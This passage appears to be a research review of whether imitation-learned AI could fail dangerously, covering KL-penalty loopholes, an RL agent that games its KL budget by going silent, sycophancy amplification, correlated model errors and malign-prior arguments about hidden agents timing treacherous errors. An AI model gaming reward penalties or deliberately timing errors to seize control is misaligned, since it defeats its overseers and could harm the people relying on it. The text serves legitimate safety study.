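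Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of selection methods, the average true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It often rises and then falls. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the best of $N$ answers with an imperfect reward model can make the answers worse once $N$ is large enough. In one of the paper's tests, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew.

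### A penalty for leaving the imitator

Developers use the penalty for straying from the base policy to prevent such problems. As of 2026 it was most often a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues it, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{imi}}(a)\, e^{\beta r(a)}.$$

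The penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the human. If the imitator takes some action 1,000 times as often as the human would, the formula keeps this excess and multiplies it further if the action has a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues address this danger in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They start with a case where the human never deletes the database, while the imitator and the trained agent each delete it 0.1% of the time. The divergence from human to imitator is then about 0.001 and the divergence from agent to imitator is zero, but the divergence from agent to human is infinite. Training an imitator normally ensures only that the divergence from human to imitator is small, so keeping the agent close to the imitator doesn't ensure that it stays close to the human.

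Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more weight. The problem arises because the recordings don't determine what the human would do in a situation that has never come up. It doesn't require an error floor, since the policies considered could include the human's own.

To see how the proof works, suppose the new situation is the first working day of 2031. For every program that might describe the researcher, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until that day and then does whatever earns the most reward, so recordings made before 2031 can't be used to tell the two apart. If the extra instruction takes 100 bits to write, the second program keeps about $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the first, however much data is collected before that day.

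An imitator acting alone would switch to the reward-seeking plan with a probability of only about one in $10^{30}$, but a trained agent can choose the plan deliberately. Doing so adds at most about 69 nats (units based on natural logarithms) to the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of $2^{100}$. This increase occurs only once, and the agent can then follow the plan indefinitely. Averaged over a project of 1.2 million keystrokes, the increase is less than 0.0001 nats per keystroke, so a limit that looks strict at each step might not prevent the switch.

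More recordings help very little, because a situation stops being new only once it is recorded, and some simple event that has never happened before is nearly always still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They also show that limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence, because the agent would then increase the probability of only the actions that maximize the reward, even if the imitation were perfect.

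The theorem shows that such policies exist within a modest budget, but not that reinforcement learning will find them. Also, no real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text.

They used reinforcement learning to train a version of the model to play a teacher talking to a student, with the original model playing the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each 256-token conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

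With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, more silence was likely under the original model, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Agents with 10 nats were silent less consistently. Agents were silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though they had less budget per token.

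A budget of 10 nats is enough to adopt a behaviour that the imitator shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you". This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

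This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can select a simple behaviour that is unlikely under the imitator and probably even rarer in people. It is weaker evidence about disasters, because the behaviour was only rude. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment did not test the theory's claim that reward-seeking plans are simple.

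They suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one. The cautious imitator caps the probability of each action, so an agent within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the human, as long as the kept models include the human's policy. Such an agent can't do anything the human would never do. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

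### What the penalty can and can't prevent

Other research supports the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies what is already in the imitator. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and Pehlevan (2025) trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text and then applied reinforcement learning for mathematics. The models converged on one dominant style of output, amplifying patterns from the first stage of training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes related evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning do better than their base models when allowed a few attempts, but that the base models often catch up when allowed many. Amplification is useful when the rare behaviour is a correct proof, but the same process would amplify a rare harmful behaviour if the reward favoured it.

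The form of the penalty matters too. In experiments with a mathematical model, *ARMOR* (2026) found that a KL penalty did not keep training both stable and improving. The penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but it doesn't require the new model to preserve everything the reference model did. Training can therefore narrow the model to a few "shortcut" behaviours with little penalty, provided the reference model already had them.

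How well the penalty works also depends on the errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that it can fail completely if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as their size grows. For example, if the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, a reward above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward but only about 0.00015 nats to the penalty. If the huge rewards are mistakes, the agent scores much higher but its work is no better.

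Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily good results if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if true quality has no upper limit. The two reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, but they think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. A bounded reward would also prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but not the one Cohen and colleagues found, which occurred even though their reward for each reply was between 0 and 1.

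Sometimes it is possible to predict which way selection will push. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that the ideal KL-penalised policy changes the frequency of any behaviour $g$ by exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

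where both averages are over the base model's own answers. The behaviour becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with high rewards. If 10% of a model's answers agree with the false belief, agreement earns one extra point and $\beta$ is 2, then training raises the share to about 45%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common, and on the rest it made agreement less common. So selection can reduce an imitator's errors as well as increase them. But to predict the direction this way, someone has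 to name the behaviour in advance and recognise it reliably in the model's answers.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious selection method that limits how far it favours high-scoring answers over typical ones. They prove that its results don't get worse as the number of samples grows. The method protects against errors in the score but not errors in the imitator, because it judges what is typical by the imitator's own probabilities.

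## Are the errors of present models random or systematic?

An ideal test of the noise assumption would be to train a model on years of one researcher's keystrokes and compare its behaviour with the researcher's. The available evidence is less direct because it comes from language models, most of which have also had reinforcement learning or other training after the imitation stage. This post-training can add some errors and remove others, so a pattern in a chatbot's errors may not come from imitation. Evidence from base models, which are trained only by imitation, is more relevant.

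### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model asked the same question many times may repeat the same wrong answer or give different answers. Statisticians call the consistent part of the error "bias" and the inconsistent part "variance". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured both in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tests included multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety.

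For the programming tasks, they ran each model 30 times per task and recorded which automatic checks its code passed. If the code fails a check in a fraction $p$ of the runs, the error on that check splits as

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is zero for a check that the code always fails and one half for a check that the code fails half the time.

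In all their tests, this share was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models also take longer on harder questions, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as model size increased, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so the remaining errors became slightly less consistent, although this trend was noisy.

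Hägele and colleagues also ran a small experiment in pure imitation. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network learned to predict the program's next step, then took 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 starting points. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

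The paper drew strong criticism on the forum LessWrong, where RobertM objected in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments on model size, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models grew. RobertM added that the measure is only a ratio, so a high value doesn't show that a model is safe. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

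*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result that longer attempts produce more varied errors. A long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. If so, the questions would cause the extra variety, whatever model answered them.

The main difficulty for the safety argument is that errors can be "inconsistent" in this sense without being random in the way the noise assumption requires. Suppose an imitator deletes the laboratory's data in 1% of its attempts at some task, always because of the same misunderstanding. By the formula above, 99% of that error is variance, and this would still be true if the misunderstanding caused ten wrong actions in a row. One of the paper's authors acknowledged in the forum discussion that they had not studied whether errors within a single attempt are correlated.

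The imitation experiment has a similar problem. The networks always chose their most likely output, so they would repeat a path exactly if they started from the same point. The variance therefore measured the spread across starting points, and it included errors that were entirely predictable from the situation.

The results do count against one kind of systematic error, in which a model errs in the same direction on every attempt. Hägele and colleagues scored the outcomes of whole attempts, so this kind of error would have appeared as bias. It was not the main source of failure in these models on long tasks with a known right answer. But they measured error from the right answer, not from what a human would have done. By their measure, a model makes no error when it correctly answers a question most people get wrong, even though it is imitating people badly.

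### Models that stand in for particular people

Studies of "digital twins", language models set up to answer as a particular person would, measure imitation more directly. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes in total.

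Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the model's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures how well the model distinguishes people who give high answers to a question from people who give low ones.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
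| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

So detailed knowledge of a person improved accuracy very little. The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The errors often had a clear direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising than their human counterparts' answers did. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes, and they didn't show some well-known human irrationalities, such as being swayed by an irrelevant third option. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

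If these errors had been independent, they would mostly have cancelled when averaged over a large group. But the twins' average answer differed from the humans' by about 0.35 standard deviations, and adding more twins would not reduce this difference. Peng and colleagues compare it to the error expected from asking only ten people.

Earlier studies had been more encouraging. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), agents based on interviews predicted people's answers to a large US social survey 83% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The figure was 66% for economic games. But agents given only demographic information scored 74% on the survey.

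Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a model can get a high score while capturing little that is specific to the individual. In all four of their datasets, a rule that predicts the average of other people's answers to each question was more accurate than the language models.

They then asked whether the models were missing something stable about each person or only random variation. An answer can be split into three parts:

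$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer to the question} + \text{stable personal difference} + \text{noise}.$$

In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Stable differences between people accounted for 61% of the variation around the average answers, and the model's predictions accounted for 5%. Most of the variation the model missed was therefore systematic, and its errors would be mostly the same if researchers asked the same people again.

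These personal differences cancel across a large group, because they are differences from the group's average, but they don't cancel for an imitator of one person. If the researcher in our example is unusually careful about backups, an imitator that behaves like an average researcher will be too careless every day.

Training on human answers did not fix this. Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained further on people's survey answers. In one, the spread of answers became more realistic, rising from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But both models became worse at predicting how a particular person differs from others on a particular question. These experiments used surveys of many people, so we can't infer from them how well a model would do after training on years of one person's behaviour.

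Newer models are not clearly better at this. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as survey respondents. The best model scored 0.81, a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.7.

The loss of variety could matter for rare situations. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with people in an experiment on buying instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. The models reproduced average preferences fairly well, but not how much the quantities people bought varied or how often people bought unusual amounts. This is only weak evidence about danger, since a model that rarely does anything unusual might also rarely do anything disastrous. But it suggests that how well a model matches average behaviour is a poor guide to how well it matches rare behaviour.

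### Drift in generated text

Base models make a different kind of error when they generate long texts. One can detect it by comparing how surprising a model finds its own text with how surprising it finds human text. Let $\hat p$ be the model's probability for the next token $y_t$, given the text so far. The two quantities at step $t$ are

$$H_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}\big[-\log \hat p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big], \qquad L_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\big[-\log \hat p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big].$$

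A perfect imitator's entropy on its own text would equal its log loss on human text at every step, because the two kinds of text would have the same distribution. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that the two quantities match at first, but that the entropy rises and the text gets worse as the model continues to write.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether larger models avoid this. They had base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, short stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose in all three kinds of text, while the log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

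Larger models did better on code but barely better on prose. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.3}$ for code and $N^{-0.05}$ for prose, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger would have a gap about 75% smaller for code but only about 20% smaller for prose. The newer families did somewhat better than the older ones, perhaps because their developers had changed the training data.

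Cao and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Suppose that a model goes off course whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training, because it has learned too little about what normally follows. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating such a token after training on $m$ tokens is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

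For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the chance falls as $m^{-1/3}$. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the chance hardly falls, because more training data keeps bringing in new rare words. A real language model is far more complicated than this, and Cao and colleagues say the explanation needs testing on more datasets, but it predicts the measured rates fairly well.

This is the clearest evidence in base models that errors depend on earlier errors. The models did not get worse at predicting later tokens when the preceding text was human-written, so the drift must come from continuing their own text. The drift is also consistently towards text that is too random. It is less clear that this is harmful, because rambling prose is not dangerous in itself, and if an AI imitating a researcher became incoherent, that might be easy to notice.

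### What post-training changes

Developers can make long text more coherent by generating unlikely tokens less often or by post-training the model. Cao and colleagues found that tuning a model to follow instructions reduced the entropy (variety) of its output but made it worse at predicting human text. In the largest models, tuning reversed the direction of the error, from too much entropy to too little.

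The same problem affects the studies of digital twins. GPT-4.1 has had extensive post-training, so its optimism and good sense may come partly from what developers rewarded rather than from a failure to learn how people behave. Peng and colleagues say the biases could come from the training text, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or the developer's instructions to the model.

The best comparison is in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026). It tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on how well they predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining and negotiation. The base models did better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. However, the post-trained models did better in one-shot textbook games, in choices between lotteries, and in the first round of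 the longer games.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart suggest that post-training pushes models towards predicting what people ought to do according to standard theory. This improves predictions when people behave that way, but not when they retaliate, return favours or adapt to what has happened so far. If that is right, a pure imitator would lack some of the directional error in digital twins. But because post-training also improved some predictions, one can't estimate a base model's errors just by subtracting the biases that post-training added.

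The survey studies are also hard to repeat with base models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) ran survey experiments on base and tuned models, sampling 200 answers to each version of a question. The tuned models' answers varied less than people's. The base models gave many more invalid answers, and their valid ones were so unstable that the paper warns against reading much into them.

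### Different models, the same mistakes

If each model's errors were independent random noise from its own training, two models would make the same mistake only as often as chance predicts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

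Later studies found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from different questions.

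Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what such correlations imply for how often two models are wrong together. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, and found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 within families of models and 0.26 between families. Two models with error rates of 10% would both accept a false claim 1% of the time if their errors were independent, 3.3% of the time at a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% at 0.36.

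Part of this agreement may come from the tests rather than the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make the most accurate models appear to share errors, because they would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Such mistakes might help explain a result in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used models to judge other models' answers. On one test, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, but the correlation between leading models and open-weight ones was 0.07. The paper does not identify the cause.

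Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. They also measured how differently the two models write by testing how well a program could compress their answers to unrelated questions together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes on all ten groups of tests, even after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of $-0.22$, but such a correlation would be surprising if the questions alone caused shared errors.

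Still, a shared mistake on a test may not be a failure of imitation. If people often choose the same wrong answer, a model that also chooses it may be copying them well.

For a single imitator, it matters more whether mistakes on different decisions occur together. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as one would expect if those questions required the same missing knowledge. When one model answered each question independently, Ali found no detectable pattern. Across 24 models, Ali found little beyond differences in overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters, and that preference came mainly from one small model.

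This is the best evidence here for the noise assumption. However, Ali found a pattern within one model when all the questions in a run used the same random seed or began with the same worked examples. An imitator's decisions during a working day also share a context, which is everything that has happened so far, so its errors are more likely to resemble those from the runs with a shared context than those from the independent runs.

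### How far the evidence supports each failure

The studies differ in how their models were trained and in what counts as an error. Both differences affect how much we can learn about imitation from each study.

| Evidence | Trained only by imitation? | Error measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues, main tests | No | Correct or intended answers |
| Hägele and colleagues, small networks | Yes | Lowest point of a surface |
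| Peng and colleagues; Ahn and colleagues | No | A particular person's answers |
| Cao and colleagues, main tests | Yes | Human text |
| Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart | Half the models | Human choices |
| Kim and colleagues | Not separated | Correct answers |

The best-supported claim is that errors depend on one another. Drift occurs in base models, measured against human text, and in four families of models. If an imitator continues from its own earlier actions, it is therefore unsafe to multiply the probabilities of ten separate mistakes as if they were independent. We don't know how large the dependence would be for actions that do serious harm.

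There is also strong evidence that the errors of post-trained models often lean in one direction, at least when the models are used in place of people. The evidence is moderate for pure imitators. Base models drift towards randomness, but nobody has shown that they drift towards particular faults, such as recklessness or approving too many requests. The theoretical example in which a rare context distorts a common one shows that such a drift could happen even with perfect training.

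The evidence that errors concentrate in rare, high-stakes situations is weak. Studies have found that rare words may lead a model into error and that models reproduce unusual purchases poorly, but none of these studies included decisions that could do irreversible harm. They also relied mostly on averages over ordinary questions, which can hide errors in rare situations.

None of the studies shows errors that serve a goal of the model's own. The small imitation experiment is slight evidence against such errors, since the larger networks' average error from the right target fell faster than the spread. But a network with 5 million parameters that copies a simple program is very different from a system that imitates a human researcher. A system that pursued its own goal in only one attempt in a thousand would also look almost entirely inconsistent by Hägele and colleagues' measure.

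## Could the errors serve a goal?

Suppose the researcher's imitator makes about 15 million keystrokes over three years and gets just one wrong. If the error falls at random, it is almost certainly a harmless typo, but if something inside the imitator chose when to make it, that one keystroke might hand over control of the laboratory's servers.

A directed error is also harder to find than a weakness in rare, high-stakes situations, because a model that misbehaves only when the opportunity is real may behave well when testers recreate the situation. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant called this the RSA-2048 problem, after a published number that nobody had factored. A model could behave well until its input contains the factors, which no tester could provide.

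Three arguments, none of them a proof, suggest that training on human behaviour could produce such a model. All three treat the learner as choosing among hypotheses about the human and preferring simple ones.

### Planning without human limits

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn something close to the planning behind human decisions, but probably not exactly the same planning. People look only so far ahead and want only so much of any one thing. The imitator might learn to plan without these limits, because "plan to finish the experiment" is a shorter description than "plan to finish the experiment with this researcher's patience, habits and scruples". A planner without limits has reasons to gain power. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. The mistakes might be harmless, and engineers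 might be able to exclude such planners from the model class.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all the data. Nobody has ever taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task, so a hypothesis on which people plan that way predicts human behavior badly. Suppose this limitless-planner hypothesis is 50 bits shorter than the human-like one, which gives it about a quadrillion times the prior weight. If the human-like hypothesis gives the researcher's actual choice a probability of 50% and the limitless-planner hypothesis gives it 1%, nine such choices cancel that advantage.

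A hypothesis could survive by being human-like in most situations and optimal in a few. Cohen and Hutter call such a hypothesis "curiously cumbersome" because it has to describe the exceptions as well as the human. They give a related answer to Yudkowsky's argument that a system able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. They say that a planning routine only produces a plan, and that something else would have to carry it out.

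Krueger thought the point about human data was very good but was not sure it was decisive. A neural network might learn planning in general before it learns human limits, leaving a dangerous period in between. For an imitator trained on recordings, this matters only if someone deploys it during that period, and its poor predictions would be a warning. The reply therefore seems strong against Krueger's argument, but it does not answer a hypothesis that predicts every recorded action correctly.

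### Agents that time their mistakes

Christiano described such a hypothesis in a 2016 essay about the universal prior, the ideal form of a preference for short programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula. The weight of a sequence of data $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ on a universal computer and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight.

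A very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that in some of these universes, agents with preferences will appear and gradually gain control of their surroundings. They may work out that their universe is simple, and that a predictor somewhere else might therefore be considering it as a hypothesis. If they want to influence that predictor's world, they can make part of their own universe reproduce data that important decisions depend on, such as our researcher's keystrokes. The predictor would then give more weight to a program that simulates their universe and outputs the data from that part, because it predicts the researcher well. At a critical moment, the agents could change the output.

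An ideal predictor favors whichever program is shorter, this one or an honest one, however fantastic the scenario sounds. The honest program has to describe the laws of physics and then specify one keyboard on one planet, which takes many bits. Christiano thinks the agents have two advantages. They can use whichever output channel is easiest to describe, and they reproduce only data that matter to someone's decisions, which narrows the possibilities.

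Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler program leaves the agents out. If the agents choose from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds, another program could sample from that distribution directly. It would predict just as well, and it would contain no agents who could choose when to make an error. Cohen and Hutter add that the agents' program needs as many bits as any other to specify the right keyboard, and that if the agents were the simplest explanation, we should believe that they are behind our own observations too.

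In the comments under his *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Cohen estimated the lengths as ranges. He gave each range a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach after an hour's thought.

| Part of the program | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not started before they evolve | 18 | 10–30 |
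| They guess correctly how to control it | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to reproduce important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a treacherous error | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with agents** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Rival that samples important data directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

Using the later figures, the rival is 51 bits shorter, so it has about two quadrillion times the weight. It is also shorter if all the values are at the low end of their ranges, or if all are at the high end.

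Christiano disputed the comparison. A program could search many universes for signals that a civilisation had deliberately made easy to find, and Christiano thought this was very likely simpler than searching for data that matter to decisions. Cohen agreed that such a search would save a significant number of bits, and guessed that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano was also surprised that Cohen's last two estimates for the agents, which total 20 bits, implied that only about one civilisation in a million would attempt this. They never agreed on which program was shorter.

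*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives another reply to Christiano, with two arguments. The first is that adding only ten bits of instructions for an agent to a theory divides the theory's prior weight by 1,024. The second is that any effort spent on a secret plan makes the theory's predictions less precise. The first argument assumes that the agent is added to an honest theory, but Christiano claims that the agent is a shortcut to the same predictions. The second argument is better, especially for a network with limited capacity.

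In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic no longer finds the argument obviously flawed but still lists many obstacles. The agents' universe must be simple, produce life fairly quickly and provide a lot of computing power, and the agents must care very much about influencing other universes. The writer guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice".

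A commenter there suggested that a standard theorem provides protection, because it limits the predictor's total error over all time to the length in bits of any correct program. Another replied that this limit can't rule out well-timed errors. Suppose the shortest correct program has a million bits. Giving the right action a probability of only one in a billion adds about 30 bits to the total error, so the theorem would allow more than 33,000 such errors, and a single one might be enough.

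### A brain that barely fits

In a 2022 forum discussion, Vanessa Kosoy gave an argument that doesn't depend on other universes. Kosoy assumes that training works roughly like Bayesian updating, with a preference for short programs that don't need too much computation. A small network can't represent a human brain, so the problem is misspecified. A large enough network can represent one, but the brain's description is so long that its prior weight is tiny. Kosoy calls this second case "pseudorealizability".

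Brains are complicated but not random, and a sophisticated reasoner could infer a good deal about them from their evolutionary history. A program built around such a reasoner could be much shorter than one that describes the brain in full. If the full description takes $10^{14}$ bits, a saving of one part in a trillion is 100 bits, which multiplies the program's prior weight by about $10^{30}$.

Kosoy expects the reasoner to be an agent because, in Kosoy's mathematical theories of rationality, reasoning this well can't be fully separated from pursuing goals. Training might then favour an agent that predicts the researcher because doing so serves its own goals. Such an agent could stop predicting the researcher when doing so no longer serves those goals.

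Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger doesn't answer this argument, because the agent explains all the data. Their reply to Christiano would answer it if some shorter program had the same insight without the agent. Cohen defended a similar idea in the 2021 discussion, arguing that a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler by itself. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. We can't keep the generating step and discard the agent if, as Kosoy claims, that step is itself an agent. So the reply to Christiano fails if reasoning this good requires goals. Kosoy's theories give some reason to think it does, but nobody has shown this for neural networks.

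Another of Cohen and Hutter's arguments comes closer. They consider an agent inside a network that copies humans during training so that it can act freely later. All it usefully does in training is approve the output of the part that imitates humans, and they say "a rock could do that". They conclude that training should replace the agent with something simpler or more useful. In Kosoy's version, the agent's own reasoning produces the predictions, so removing that reasoning would make the predictions worse. Cohen and Hutter reply to a similar case that if the same weights both imitate the human and decide whether to cooperate, training will gradually wear away the decision-making. That might remove the goal and leave the reasoning, but only if the two can be separated.

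They also argue that a goal-directed process inside a predictor has no reason to think it acts on the outside world. It has only affected a computation that ends with the prediction, and the simplest account of its actions ends there too. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's older worry that a process directing a predictor's attention would seize resources to predict better. The argument is less reassuring about an agent that can deduce how brains evolved, because such an agent might also deduce what people do with its predictions.

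Someone else in Kosoy's discussion objected that a good hypothesis must also run quickly. Many simple programs can use a lot of computation to learn better, but few can do so with little computation, so a short program of this kind might be too slow to fit in a network. Kosoy answered that simulating a brain already takes so much computation that the agent would add little to the total. Kosoy also found it very plausible that the language models of 2022 were nowhere near this stage, but could not name a milestone that would show when a model was near it.

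### The cost of asking

The cautious imitator that asks for help has a defence against malign hypotheses (those that contain such an agent). As long as it is still considering the true hypothesis, a timed mistake only makes it ask a question. But it may have to ask many questions, about $N$ in Christiano's example of $N$ models that take turns to err.

Kosoy proposed a rule that needs fewer if the malign hypotheses have little weight. Let $\epsilon$ be an upper limit on their combined prior weight and $\delta$ a lower limit on the weight of the true hypothesis. To keep things simple, suppose that each decision is a yes or a no and that the human never acts at random. The imitator first discards every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$. At each decision it adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses on each side, $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$. It says yes if no survivor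 predicts no, or if

$$p_{\text{yes}} > p_{\text{no}} + \epsilon,$$

and it treats no in the same way. Otherwise it asks.

The malign hypotheses can't create a majority this large, because their total weight is at most $\epsilon$. Whenever the imitator answers, it gives the answer that the other hypotheses would have given on their own. Kosoy assumes that following these hypotheses is safe.

When the imitator asks, the two sides are within $\epsilon$ of each other, so the answer removes about half the surviving weight. After roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)$ questions, only about $\epsilon$ is left. From then on each question removes at least one hypothesis, and since each weighs at least $\delta$, there can be only about $\epsilon/\delta$ of them. The total is roughly

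$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and $\delta$ is one in a million, the rule needs about ten questions plus a thousand. In Christiano's example, $\epsilon$ is almost 1 and $\delta$ is $1/N$, so the rule needs about $N$ questions again.

Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for an ideal Bayesian predictor of a human who never acts at random. For other humans, where treachery can consist of small shifts in probability, he expected a figure more like $\epsilon^2/\delta^2$. The main open problem is the size of $\epsilon/\delta$, and he thought there was a significant probability that it is $2^{100}$ or more. Asking $2^{100}$ questions at 20,000 a day would take over $10^{23}$ years.

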